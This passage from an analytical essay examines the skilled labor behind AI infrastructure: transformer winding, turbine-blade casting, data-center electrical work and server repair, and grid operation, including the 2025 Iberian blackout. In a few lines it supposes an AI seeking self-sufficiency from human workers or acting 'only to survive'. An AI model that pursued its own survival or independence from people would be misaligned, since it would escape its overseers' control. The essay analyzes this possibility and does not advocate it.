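| None | 2–4 years | 3–5 years | 3–5 years |
| Skilled winders available at once | 2–4 years | None | 2–4 years |
| Equipment available at once | None | 3–5 years | 3–5 years |

These figures are rough because trainees do useful work long before they master the job, and a plant with idle machines could expand as soon as it found winders. Still, even a perfect winding robot might bring a new factory forward by only a year or so. It would help most in existing factories where winding is the slowest step.

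Manufacturers' caution accounts for more of the delay. An analyst at BloombergNEF told pv magazine that demand was flat for a decade, some factories closed, and companies fear the current boom will pass. S&P Global also reports that the industry cut capacity when orders were slow. Manufacturers also need more core steel and more engineers trained to design transformers for individual projects. Hitachi Energy's new Virginia factory is due to open in 2028.

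Some of the queue for transformers may not reflect real demand. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports that some brokers see no true shortage and blame the way buyers purchase. Some buyers reserve factory slots before choosing a site, which lends this view some support, since a few of those projects will presumably never go ahead. But such orders probably do not explain most of the increase, given that American prices have risen by about 80%.

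### Gas-turbine blades

Data-center developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection increasingly generate their own power, often with gas turbines, but they have to wait for those too. GE Vernova, one of the three largest turbine makers, told investors in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reserved slots. It aimed to be building 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026. At that rate, the backlog would take four years to clear.

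The blades in the hottest part of a turbine are among its hardest parts to make. Foundry workers form a wax model of the blade around a ceramic core and coat it with more ceramic. They melt out the wax, pour in a nickel alloy under vacuum and cool it so slowly and evenly that the best blades solidify as a single crystal. They then dissolve the core, which leaves channels for cooling air. Robots often dip the wax models in the ceramic, while people assemble and touch up the wax, finish the metal and inspect it. A few specialist foundries, such as Howmet and Precision Castparts, do much of this work and also cast blades for jet engines, so power companies can compete with the aircraft industry for existing foundry workers, which is quicker than training new ones.

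*Thoughts on the AI buildout*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, treats turbine supply as mainly an investment problem. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi expect to earn about $100 billion from 100 gigawatts of gas turbines over five years. Together they invest about $5 billion a year across all their businesses, partly because overexpansion in the early 2000s nearly bankrupted some makers. If AI companies paid double for the turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. Power generation is about 7% of a data center's cost, so paying double might be worth it to get power sooner.

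This is a good argument that factory capacity would respond to higher prices. It is weaker on labor, because the essay leaves out how long foundries take to train people. Money can attract workers from other industries and pay for extra shifts, but workers still need time to gain experience with a difficult casting.

### Would the smallest trades be automated last?

Far fewer people align mirrors or wind transformers than drive trucks. If every job needs its own robot, these small trades seem likely to be the last automated. Suppose a winding robot costs $50 million to develop and replaces 40 people who cost $100,000 a year each (hypothetical numbers). Ignoring the cost of building and running it, the robot would take twelve and a half years to pay for itself. If it replaced 4,000 people, it would take less than seven weeks.

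This calculation counts only wages. When a small trade limits the output of a much larger industry, automating it also brings in the profit on the larger industry's extra output. ASML paid Zeiss SMT €4.41 billion in 2025 and would buy more optics if it could. A robot that let Zeiss make mirrors for a few more scanners each year at Oberkochen could repay a large investment even if it replaced no workers. Transformer makers with three-year order backlogs have a similar incentive to automate.

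The argument is therefore strongest for trades that are small and cause no trouble. One example might be the half-dozen people who mix the rubber for a particular vacuum seal. Their wages cost little and the seals always arrive on time, so nobody has a reason to study the job, let alone automate it. The lack of these workers would hold up production only after they were gone. Such jobs are also the most likely to be missing from any list of what AI needs, so an AI or its human overseers could easily conclude too early that the AI was self-sufficient.

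The argument also depends on each new task remaining expensive to automate, however much robots have already learned. Cotra disputes this in her conversation with Lee, comparing physical work with the history of cognitive automation. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess separately, with methods that had little other use. Later, developers trained AI systems on a very broad range of material, and the systems became able to code, write essays, converse and answer history questions at around the same time, without anyone having to make a business case for the history questions. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same path, with self-driving cars as an intermediate stage, more general than factory robots but still able only to drive. A general-purpose robot could then learn to wind coils or mix rubber for little more than the cost of demonstrating the task.

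For this to work, skill has to carry over from common tasks to rare ones, and the robots' hands have to be good enough for the most delicate work. The comparison with language is weakest on training data. People had written a vast amount about even obscure subjects before anyone trained a chatbot, but they have recorded very little about how it feels to tighten a coil correctly. How easily a robot could make up for this with practice depends on the trade. It could wind scrap copper all day and test the result, but an error in a mirror might show up only after months of work, on a part that very few factories can replace.

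Somebody also has to install the robots in the workshops. If general-purpose robots could take over completely at 99% of ASML's suppliers, 51 suppliers would still need people, and some of those might be the only source of their part. Lee instead expects cheaper, specialized robots to do 95 to 99% of a job and a person to do the rest. Small trades would then shrink but not disappear. If each of the 5,100 suppliers kept one post staffed around the clock, which takes 4.2 people, ASML's direct suppliers alone would still need about 21,000 people.

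### Designing the skill out

A manufacturer can also change the product so that making it no longer requires the rare skill, as Nvidia did on a small scale with its quick-assembly tray. Lee mentions redesigning the world's machines with bigger knobs so that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could operate them.

Chip designers can do without Zeiss's EUV mirrors if they accept larger features or more exposures with DUV machines. Canon and Nikon compete with ASML in DUV, so such a design could avoid Zeiss entirely. The chips would use more electricity for the same work, and the extra exposures would lower yield and give every fab technician more to do. An AI that only wanted to survive might accept these drawbacks, but one competing with human companies for customers probably couldn't.

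The simplest change to transformers is to standardize them, which would save engineering time but would not remove the need for winding. Solid-state transformers go further by replacing much of the copper and steel with power electronics. They are still far from replacing the largest units, and because they need chips, they would shift part of the dependence from winding shops back to chip fabs.

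Solar power needs no turbine blades, so it replaces a few highly skilled foundry workers with many less skilled installers. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a single one-gigawatt data center would need 30,000 people and 20,000 acres (about 80 square kilometers) of panels and batteries, assuming the panels turn to follow the sun. The engineer Austin Vernon suggests fixing them to the ground instead, which might take only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers. Each panel would generate less, but panels are cheap enough to install more of them. The panels and batteries still have to come from factories with their own suppliers.

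Redesign works only if a worse or more expensive product is acceptable and the new parts don't depend on some other rare skill. It also takes time, because somebody has to test the new design, build factories for it and make enough of the product before the old supply runs out. An AI would find this much easier while the people with the old skill were still at work.

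## Wiring data centers and keeping their servers running

Electricians have to connect every piece of electrical equipment between the grid and the chips, including transformers, before an AI can use it. Once the servers are running, technicians do most of the daily work, finding and replacing whatever fails.

### From the utility connection to the rack

Power reaches a large data center at high voltage because delivering the same amount of power then takes less current and thinner cables. Transformers lower the voltage in steps. The switchgear near them consists of rows of metal cabinets with circuit breakers that can cut off one part of the building while the rest keeps running. If the grid fails, batteries immediately take over until the generators start. Cables or enclosed copper bars carry the power through the hall to the racks.

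To build this path, electricians mount trays and metal pipes, pull the cables through, strip the ends, press a metal lug onto each one and bolt it to a copper bar with a torque wrench. Before they switch anything on, they test the insulation at high voltage and check that the three phases of the supply are in the right order. They also lock the breakers upstream so that nobody can energize a cable a colleague is handling. Meanwhile, pipefitters weld the cooling-water pipes, often in the same crowded spaces.

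CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by a Washington think tank, says a typical AI rack draws 40 to 50 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 in a traditional data center. Even that is out of date, since a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws 132 kilowatts, according to Dwarkesh Podcast. At a given voltage, more power means more current, and the heat in an electrical joint rises with the square of the current:

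P = I² × R

The heat a joint gives off, in watts, equals the square of the current in amperes times the joint's resistance in ohms. A joint that carries 1,000 amperes and has a resistance of 10 millionths of an ohm gives off 10 watts, which the surrounding copper easily conducts away. If a badly tightened bolt raises the resistance twentyfold, the joint gives off 200 watts. The metal oxidizes, the bolt loosens as the copper expands and contracts, and the resistance keeps rising until the insulation burns. At a tenth of the current, the same bad joint gives off only 2 watts, so the fault could go unnoticed while the hall has few servers.

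A wrong breaker setting can do as much damage as a loose bolt. Every large breaker has settings for how much current it allows and how long it delays before opening. When a short circuit occurs in one rack, the small breaker nearest to it should open first. Suppose that breaker takes a tenth of a second to open, and the hall's main breaker should take three-tenths. If someone has left the main breaker set to a twentieth of a second, it opens first and shuts down the whole hall. Engineers calculate the settings in advance, but someone has to enter them on each breaker, and a mistake can go unnoticed until the first short circuit.

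Commissioning should catch both kinds of error before the servers arrive. Engineers start each machine alone, then test each system with its controls, and finally test everything together. They bring in load banks, which are large heaters that draw as much power and give off as much heat as the future servers, and they use a thermal camera to look for hot joints. For liquid-cooled racks, the heaters must also warm the coolant. Pipefitters must flush the pipes first, because welding debris could block the narrow channels that cool the chips.

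In the last test, the engineers cut off the utility supply. The batteries must carry the load, the generators must start and share it, and the cooling must recover before the hall gets too hot. The team then repeats the test with a generator or pump out of service. An AI could plan these tests and read the results, but it would still need people to move the load banks, open the cabinets and tighten the bolts.

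### Five person-years per megawatt

To estimate how much labor the AI boom requires, CSIS multiplies new capacity by fixed amounts of work:

L = 5D + 6G + 0.05T

L is person-years of on-site work. D, G and T are the megawatts of new data centers, power plants and transmission. The work covers ten groups of occupations, including electricians, pipefitters, supervisors and office staff.

Building one gigawatt of data centers takes 5,000 person-years by this formula. CSIS estimates that electricians work about 1,800 hours per megawatt, or 1.8 million hours per gigawatt, which is 900 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. If construction lasted two years, the site would need 2,500 people on average, 450 of them electricians. Building a power plant with the same capacity would take another 6,000 person-years.

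The total looks about right. The formula gives 6,000 person-years for the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Dwarkesh Podcast reports a workforce of over 5,000 there and says a data center of that size takes about two years to build. A workforce that peaked at 5,000 and averaged 3,000 over those two years would match the formula.

The figure for electricians is less reliable. CSIS assumed the total of five person-years and divided it among the trades using government statistics on nonresidential building in general, so the 1,800 hours are a modeled estimate, not a measurement from a building site. The real number may be much higher, since a data center contains far more electrical equipment than a school or a shop. Denser racks tend to reduce the hours because there are fewer connections to make. A megawatt fills 20 to 25 racks at 40 to 50 kilowatts each, but only about eight at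 132 kilowatts.

CSIS calculates that the United States would need roughly 63,000 extra skilled workers by 2030 if AI investment peaked in 2025 and then fell, as in the dot-com bust. It would need more than 100,000 if the boom lasted until 2028, and more than 140,000 if it continued through 2030. The building boom was still strong in late 2026, so the lowest estimate already looks too low.

The highest scenario includes 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity. If the country also built 50 gigawatts of data-center capacity, the formula would give 550,000 person-years, or about 138,000 workers at a time over four years, which is close to CSIS's figure of 140,000. More than half of those workers would be building power plants, so the CSIS figure is not an estimate of how many people it takes to wire data centers.

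### Are there enough electricians?

An American electrician's apprenticeship takes four to five years, with around 2,000 hours of on-the-job training each year. Someone who started in late 2026 would finish in 2030 or 2031. CSIS thinks the shortage of instructors may be the biggest limit on training more people. Electricians with data-center experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year in the field, while teaching often pays $50,000 to $70,000.

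In a 2026 survey of construction firms by two industry bodies, 58% said data centers had increased competition for workers and 36% said data centers made openings harder to fill, according to Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*. Skillit, a hiring platform for the building trades, puts pay on data-center projects about 32% above other construction. The gap can be much wider locally. Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals* cites a CNBC report in which a master electrician in Abilene said that data-center jobs paid at least three times what he could offer and that a local firm had lost 42 workers in one day.

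The same coverage often cites a builders' association's estimate that construction needs 349,000 additional workers in 2026. That estimate covers all American construction, as Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) points out, so it is of little use for measuring AI's demand for labor.

None of these figures shows a national shortage of electricians to wire data centers. By CSIS's estimate of the labor needed per gigawatt, 50 gigawatts would take 45,000 electrician-years. Over four years, that would occupy about 11,000 electricians at a time, or 1.4% of the roughly 800,000 in the United States. Even if the work took three times as much labor as CSIS estimates, the share would be only about 4%.

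Data-center owners can also afford to hire electricians away from other builders. Dwarkesh Podcast's figures imply that a megawatt of AI data center costs roughly $30 million to $50 million, most of it for chips. Assuming a person-year of construction work costs $150,000, five person-years cost $750,000, or around 2% of the total. Tripling the workers' pay would add about 4% to the project's cost. As a result, people who want a house or a shop wired bear most of the shortage.

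Experienced workers are harder to hire than beginners. AJC's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026) describes the lack of skilled workers as a limit on how quickly projects can be built. Boyd Worsham, who heads one of the two organizations behind the survey, told the newspaper that data center jobs overwhelm even him, after 45 years in the industry, and that the industry puts people who have never been on a building site to work on the country's largest projects. His organization develops training for the trades, so he has some interest in stressing the difficulty. But while a beginner can usefully pull cable under supervision long before qualifying, checking breaker settings or finding the cause of a failed test takes people who have done it before.

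### Factory-built halls and construction robots

Dwarkesh Podcast compares today's data-center construction to building a car in the driveway from parts shipped from all over the world. Builders could instead assemble whole computing halls in factories, with the racks wired and the cooling and batteries installed, then slide them into position on site. This might replace 18 months of on-site construction. The argument is about what would be possible, and it includes no measurement of the labor saved.

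Builders already buy some electrical rooms and cooling units ready-assembled, but the largest sites still employ thousands of people. Meta expects its Hyperion data center in Louisiana to create 7,500 construction jobs, according to Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. We can't tell from such headcounts how many more people the project would have needed without factory-built parts.

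Some of the labor also just moves to the factory. If half of the 1.8 million electrician-hours needed per gigawatt moved there, and factory workers did that work twice as fast as it would be done on site, hours on site would fall by half, to 900,000. Total hours would fall by only a quarter, to 1.35 million. Electricians would still have to run the cables from the utility connection, join the modules and help with commissioning.

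Factory work is easier to automate, though, because the same cabinet arrives at the same station in the same position every time. On a building site, the worker has to move to each connection and reach around whatever other crews have already installed. Making the work easier for robots may therefore matter more than the labor that factory-built modules save now.

Robots on building sites mostly do narrow, repetitive jobs, such as printing the floor plan onto bare concrete or drilling holes in ceilings. Under30CEO also mentions automation that handles some of the hardest manual steps in pipefitting. These machines save effort, but none can follow a drawing from the switchgear to the rack and make the connections along the way. If machines began to take over the trade, the peak number of workers per megawatt, which was above four at Abilene, would fall, and the change would show up in local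 newspapers and permit applications.

### The technician's ticket

Monitoring software is usually the first to detect a failed server. It stops sending work to the machine and opens a ticket. A data-center technician then goes to the rack, checks the serial number to avoid removing a working server, switches off the failed one, disconnects its cables and coolant hoses, and slides it out. The technician replaces the faulty part, or the whole board if only the manufacturer can repair it, and tests the server before it returns to service.

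An optical link is a glass fiber with a transceiver at each end, a small plug that turns electrical signals into light and back. A speck of dust can block the light, so when a link fails, the technician first unplugs it, cleans it and plugs it back in. If that doesn't work, the technician replaces the transceiver and then the fiber. Facility technicians handle the pumps. To replace one, they close the valves on either side, swap the pump while a second one keeps the water moving, and let the trapped air out.

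The best recent figures on how often AI servers fail come from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job that used about 32,000 GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. The job was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory accounted for 23% of all interruptions, and network switches and cables for 5%. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions.

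Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. All the GPUs normally have to stop and restart together, which takes up to ten minutes at that scale and leaves only 44% of the time for training. The team changed the software so that only the group of GPUs containing the fault drops out while the others continue, which raised the share of time spent training to 80%. Repairs became less urgent, even though the hardware was no more reliable, because a broken server can wait for the morning shift if training continues without it.

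Most interruptions don't require a technician. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a Korean cluster of 63 servers with 504 newer Nvidia GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days. That is about twice Meta's rate per server, though 17 is a small number and the two companies count failures differently. The GPU driver logged an error code for ten of the failures, and for all ten, Nvidia's prescribed response was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server.

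A few bad machines also cause much of the trouble. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese phone maker vivo, notes that machines that have failed once are more likely to fail again, even after repair. An operator with spare servers can improve a cluster by switching off the least reliable machines.

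Software is good at finding the faulty server. When Meta's team deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, its diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. But engineers still have to trace some faults themselves. In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions involved wrong numbers rather than a crash, and each investigation took them several hours to several days. They traced the problem to seven servers, which somebody then had to repair or replace.

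### How long the servers would last without repairs

If each server has the same constant chance λ of failing permanently in any month, the fraction still working after t months is e^(−λt). Half are left when e^(−λt) = 1/2, which gives

t = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many failures requiring repair by the manufacturer. At those rates, half the hardware would fail within 14 to 35 months if nobody repaired it. Vivo's engineers cut their daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. If that rate is per machine, the time for half the machines to fail without repairs rises from 35 days to nearly two years.

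| Hardware | Reported rate | Half have failed after |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's AI clusters | 2–5% a month | 14–35 months |
| Vivo's cluster, after improvements | 0.1% a day | 23 months |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 10 months, if no server ever came back |
| Alibaba's links between servers and rack switches | 0.057% a month | 101 years |

Meta's figure greatly overstates permanent loss, because most of its servers returned to service. The formula may also overstate losses in general. If a few bad machines cause most of the failures, the failure rate falls once they are gone, and the remaining servers last longer than the average rate would imply. But parts such as fans and pumps wear out with age, so their failure rate rises.

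Estimates for network links differ even more. In an example from *MCCL* (2026), each link between a server and its switch lasts five years on average, so a cluster with 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports a rate measured at Alibaba that would give 100,000 links only 57 failures a month, or one every 13 hours. Alibaba also connects each server to two switches, so losing one doesn't cut the server off.

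### Why a whole hall can stop much sooner

If the cooling fails, an AI loses all its computing power, however many servers still work, whereas losing half the servers removes only half. Data centers therefore install spare pumps, breakers and power supplies, but most of a spare's value comes from having someone repair the part it replaces.

Suppose a hall needs one pump and has two, each with an average life of five years and a constant failure rate. If technicians always replace a broken pump within a day, both will be out at the same time about once in 4,600 years. If nobody replaces the first pump that breaks, both will be out after an average of seven and a half years.

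A real hall needs many such pairs, including valves, controllers and power supplies. With 20 of them and the same average life, the chance that every pair still has a working member after a year without repairs is

(1 − (1 − e^(−0.2))²)²⁰ ≈ 0.51

So the hall would have about an even chance of stopping within a year. At IBM's failure rates, 55 to 79% of its servers would still be working. If technicians repaired each fault within a day, a double failure would stop the hall about once in 230 years. All of these inputs are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on the exact values. Cooling hardly appears in Meta's list of interruptions because facility technicians usually fix the first fault before a second one can do harm.

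The calculation assumes that parts fail independently, but a single event can disable both a part and its spare. In 2023 a dip in the utility supply tripped cooling units at a Microsoft data center in Australia. Too few staff were on site to restart them, so automatic controls shut down servers to protect them from the heat, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics*.

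Events like this leave little time to send for help. If a one-megawatt hall has five cubic meters of water in its cooling loop and nothing carries the heat away, the water warms by one degree Celsius every 21 seconds, so a margin of 20 degrees lasts seven minutes. Better software could have restarted the units in Australia without anyone walking over to them, and it would cost less than a robot. A burst hose or seized pump would still need physical repair.

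### How many people run a data center

AI data centers typically employ between 15 and 300 people, according to a Data Centre Geeks analysis reported by Information Age. The analysis counts one permanent job for every $33 million invested. If data centers cost $30 million to $50 million per megawatt, that is roughly one job per megawatt. At the same cost per megawatt, Meta's $50 billion Hyperion, with 1,000 permanent jobs, would have between 0.6 and 1 job per megawatt. The backers of a planned site in Queensland promise 1,400 direct jobs, twice as many as the analysis's ratio would give, but developers who want local support have an incentive to give high estimates.

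At one job per megawatt, a gigawatt site employs about 1,000 people, so after five years, running it has taken as much labor as building it. The staff includes security guards and managers as well as technicians. In 2022, seven older data center buildings belonging to the operator NTT had a combined staff of about 150, according to IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience*. That is about 21 people per building, enough to keep five on duty around the clock.

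In the latest Uptime Institute survey, more than half of data center operators reported trouble finding qualified candidates, a marked increase from the year before, according to IT Brew. Companies are fairly confident that they can train beginners, but they lack experienced senior staff, and some are persuading experts to delay retirement.

### What robots do in data centers

Meta has been testing robots as technicians in its AI data centers. A pair of two-armed robots from the startup Watney Robotics has practiced swapping network cables in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Other robots switch servers off and on or push loose components back into place. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's interviews with current and former employees, reports that the Watney robots are slower than people and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that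 robots can't handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems.

An anonymous Meta worker estimated that a successful cable robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some roles. This number, which headlines have emphasized, is one person's guess about a system that doesn't work well enough yet. Even if it is right, the staff could shrink by less than 80%, because someone might still have to be on hand for the rest.

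Simpler machines have got further, and several Meta sites use autonomous vehicles to move heavy racks and take inventory. The vehicles have trouble with corners and cables, and their cameras can't tell a green light from a red one. *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026) describes another device already in service, a mechanical finger that presses a computer's power button when a remote operator tells it to. Bai also notes that robots in earlier industry trials sometimes crushed servers during simple tasks. The head of a rival robotics company told WIRED that there had been many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

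Microsoft has taken a different approach, with small robots built for single tasks. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) presents prototypes that clean and reseat optical transceivers and replace fibers. The software that runs the network directly controls them. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft Research details early stage modular robotics for data centers*, the team rejects human-shaped robots and humanlike grippers for most data-center tasks and says it is "at the very start of this journey". Cables are a large part of the difficulty. Microsoft explains that they overlap, hide one another from the camera and bend when touched, so a robot reaching for one plug may disturb several others.

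Other companies are investing in humanoid robots. ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* (2026) reports that the American company Hyperscale Data announced in June 2026 that a subsidiary would start building its first 30 humanoids that summer. Hyperscale Data plans to use such robots in its own data center in Michigan. This is only a plan, and the company also wants to sell the robots, so it is weak evidence that humanoids can do the work.

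In the best-known trial of a data center without staff, Microsoft lowered a sealed cylinder with 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, in 2018 and left it closed for two years, with no robots inside. It reported a failure rate one-eighth of that of a comparable group on land, and suspected that the dry nitrogen inside and the absence of people bumping into equipment had helped. At that rate, it would take eight times as long for half the servers to fail. But these were ordinary servers, not racks of AI chips running close to their limits, and people on shore still supplied the power. Microsoft has since ended the project.

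### A building designed around the robot

Server repair is easier to set up for robots than wiring is, because the owner chooses the equipment and its layout. That control could matter more than any improvement in robot hands. One large hall may hold thousands of identical servers at known heights and distances. Designers can leave room for a robot arm, put every connector on the front, and replace loose cables with plugs that connect when the server slides in.

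*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) takes this idea furthest, because technicians couldn't make routine visits to orbit. Nobody has built such a data center. In the paper's design, processors, storage and transceivers sit in cartridges. A machine like those in automated tape libraries would replace faulty cartridges and check the electrical, optical and cooling connections. The design uses a specialized machine for these common tasks because it can fail in fewer ways than a general-purpose arm. More dexterous arms would service power and cooling equipment, and an external arm or a visiting vehicle would handle large radiators and solar panels.

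Dense cabling makes the newest AI racks harder to handle, but it increases computing speed, and customers will pay more for speed than for racks that a robot can repair. That could change quickly if robots became good enough for the savings to matter, since owners replace the chips about every three years anyway. The white paper *Autonomous Datacenter Operations* predicted in 2020 that within 20 years machines would be able to do nearly all of the physical work of running data centers. Six years later, server repair looks on course for that, but there has been much less progress in automating work in the power and cooling rooms.

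An electrician's work offers fewer such shortcuts. Sites differ in their utility connections, their layouts and the mistakes earlier crews made. An AI that had stopped growing could do without most of this work, but not all of it. Electricians and pipefitters have to return to old halls when new generations of racks draw more power, and breakers, batteries and transformers age even if the racks never change.

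In Thanksgiving week of 2022, for example, a transformer failed a test at one of NTT's data centers. Kurt Bogle, who was in charge of the seven buildings, had to find a spare during the holiday and arrange the swap with the site's managers without interrupting service. A robot that changes server cartridges could not have helped him with either task.

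## Operating power plants and repairing the grid

Most data centers draw their electricity from a grid. Automatic controls correct small mismatches between generation and consumption, and people deal with what the controls can't fix. How soon they have to act depends on the problem:

| Time available | Typical problem | Who or what responds |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Short circuit on a line | Relays open the circuit breakers |
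| Seconds | A power plant drops out | Controls at other plants raise output |
| Minutes to hours | Overloaded line, wrong voltage, bad forecast | System operators change plants' output and switch equipment |
| Hours to days | Plant shutdown, late fuel, leaking boiler | Plant operators and mechanics |
| Days to weeks | Broken poles, flooded substation | Line and substation crews |
| Months to years | Bad relay settings, too few lines | Protection engineers and planners |

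### From seconds to months

When a power plant suddenly shuts down, the remaining generators slow slightly and the grid's frequency falls. At first it falls by

R = (f₀ × ΔP) / (2 × H × S)

hertz per second. Here f₀ is the normal frequency (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in the United States), ΔP is the lost generation, and S is the capacity of the generators still connected. H is the grid's inertia, the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply their full output from their motion alone. Suppose an isolated European grid with an inertia of 2 seconds loses generation equal to 4% of its capacity. Its frequency falls by half a hertz per second, so within two seconds it would reach 49 hertz, where relays start to disconnect customers. Controls at the other plants normally raise output in time to prevent this. An operator would still be reading the alarm.

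System operators take over in the following minutes. They start other plants to rebuild the reserve that the controls have just used, or arrange imports from a neighboring grid. Software keeps calculating what would happen if any single line or plant failed next. If a failure would cause an overload, the operator shifts generation elsewhere or switches in another line before it happens.

The crew at the plant that shut down has to find out why. The Department of Energy's *Career Map* for plant operators lists tasks such as reading gauges, adjusting controls, checking for signs of trouble, and starting and stopping turbines. Suppose a gas turbine stopped because a sensor showed low oil pressure. One operator studies the readings while another checks the machine for a leak, because a broken sensor and a broken pump can look the same on a screen. With a new sensor, the turbine might be running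 again within hours, but a bearing that has run dry could take months to repair. Between shutdowns, crews take fuel deliveries, change air filters, treat boiler water to keep it from corroding the tubes, and walk through the plant on every shift.

Line workers first make the line safe by opening switches and attaching grounding devices. *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*, an entry in the American occupational database O*NET OnLine, lists these steps near the top of its tasks. The crew then clears fallen trees, sets a new pole, mounts the crossarm and transformer, pulls the wire to the right tension and joins it. Finally, they remove the grounds, check that everyone is clear and tell the control room that it can restore power.

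Protection engineers work furthest in advance. They calculate the current, voltage or frequency at which each relay should disconnect equipment, and the delay before it does. A bad relay setting, like a bad breaker setting inside a data center, can go unnoticed for years.

### Certificates, training and headcounts

NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, requires certification for system operators at organizations that directly affect the grid's reliability, according to *How to Study for the NERC Certification Exam*, a guide from the training company HSI. NERC offers four exams for different control-room roles, and operators must meet continuing-education requirements every three years. HSI's *How to get NERC Certified* describes each exam as a three-hour multiple-choice test that anyone who wants the job can take. Today's AI models could probably pass it, so the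 exam itself is unlikely to keep them out of the control room.

Gaining experience takes longer than earning the certificate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates in *How to Become a Power Plant Operator, Distributor, or Dispatcher* that plant operators and dispatchers need several years of on-site training to become fully competent. Nuclear reactor operators also need a federal license. Truity's career guide *Line Installer or Repairer* puts line workers' apprenticeships at up to three years, though some programs take closer to four.

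The United States had 43,700 power plant operators, distributors and dispatchers in 2025. It had 127,400 power-line workers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*. If a twentieth of the two groups' work serves AI, AI's proportional share is about 8,600 people. As in a fab, the minimum crew is larger than the proportional share.

### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

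On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), which summarizes the official inquiry. ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission operators. Experts from two unaffected operators led the inquiry's panel of 49.

The cause was excess voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without delivering net energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

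*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how operators responded when power began to swing back and forth across the grid half an hour before the collapse. Spanish and French operators switched in more lines, reduced the flow between their countries and changed the setting of a direct-current link. These measures stopped the swings but left lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. The Spanish operators asked for another power plant in the south to start up, but it could not be ready in time.

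Operators also had shunt reactors in reserve. They had needed to disconnect some while the voltage was low during the swings, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). They switched the reactors by hand and ran out of time to connect the rest.

At 12:32:57 a relay disconnected a transformer in Granada that was carrying 355 megawatts. Nineteen seconds later 727 megawatts of solar generation disconnected in Badajoz, followed within about a second by another 928 megawatts in five provinces. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. Relays started cutting off customers as the frequency fell, but this measure is designed for a shortage of power and could not correct the excess voltage. The Iberian grid had collapsed by 12:33:24,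 27 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected.

More operators on shift would hardly have helped. A simple automatic controller without AI might have connected the reactors in time. The panel wants automation to replace such manual intervention, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

Much of the failure came from settings and rules that engineers and regulators should have fixed months or years earlier. The Granada relay reacted to excess voltage although the transmission side of the transformer was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435. At least ten disconnections broke the applicable rules, and the limit, which left little room before relays would act, came from a 1998 grid code, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage.

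Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blames conventional plants that did not control voltage as the rules required, and argues that shunt reactors cannot replace plants that do. The company has an obvious interest in this explanation. The panel also found that some conventional plants did not meet the requirements, but it lists this as one of several causes, along with Red Eléctrica's manual switching. An AI running the control room that day would have faced the same badly set relays and unresponsive plants.

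### Starting again

Most power plants need electricity to start, so operators restart a dead grid with power from a neighboring grid that is still running or from the few plants that can start unaided. They energize some lines and reconnect customers in small blocks, so that generation can keep up with demand. Once several areas are running, operators synchronize and connect them.

Spain could use power from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running, to restart its own. A substation near the French border had power again at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). The link to Morocco followed at 13:04, and several Spanish hydroelectric plants were starting up by about 13:30. Portugal borders only Spain, so it had to rely on two of its own plants. Both failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, according to ENTSO-E (2025). Portugal's transmission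 grid was complete again at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00, Spain had restored 99.95% of demand.

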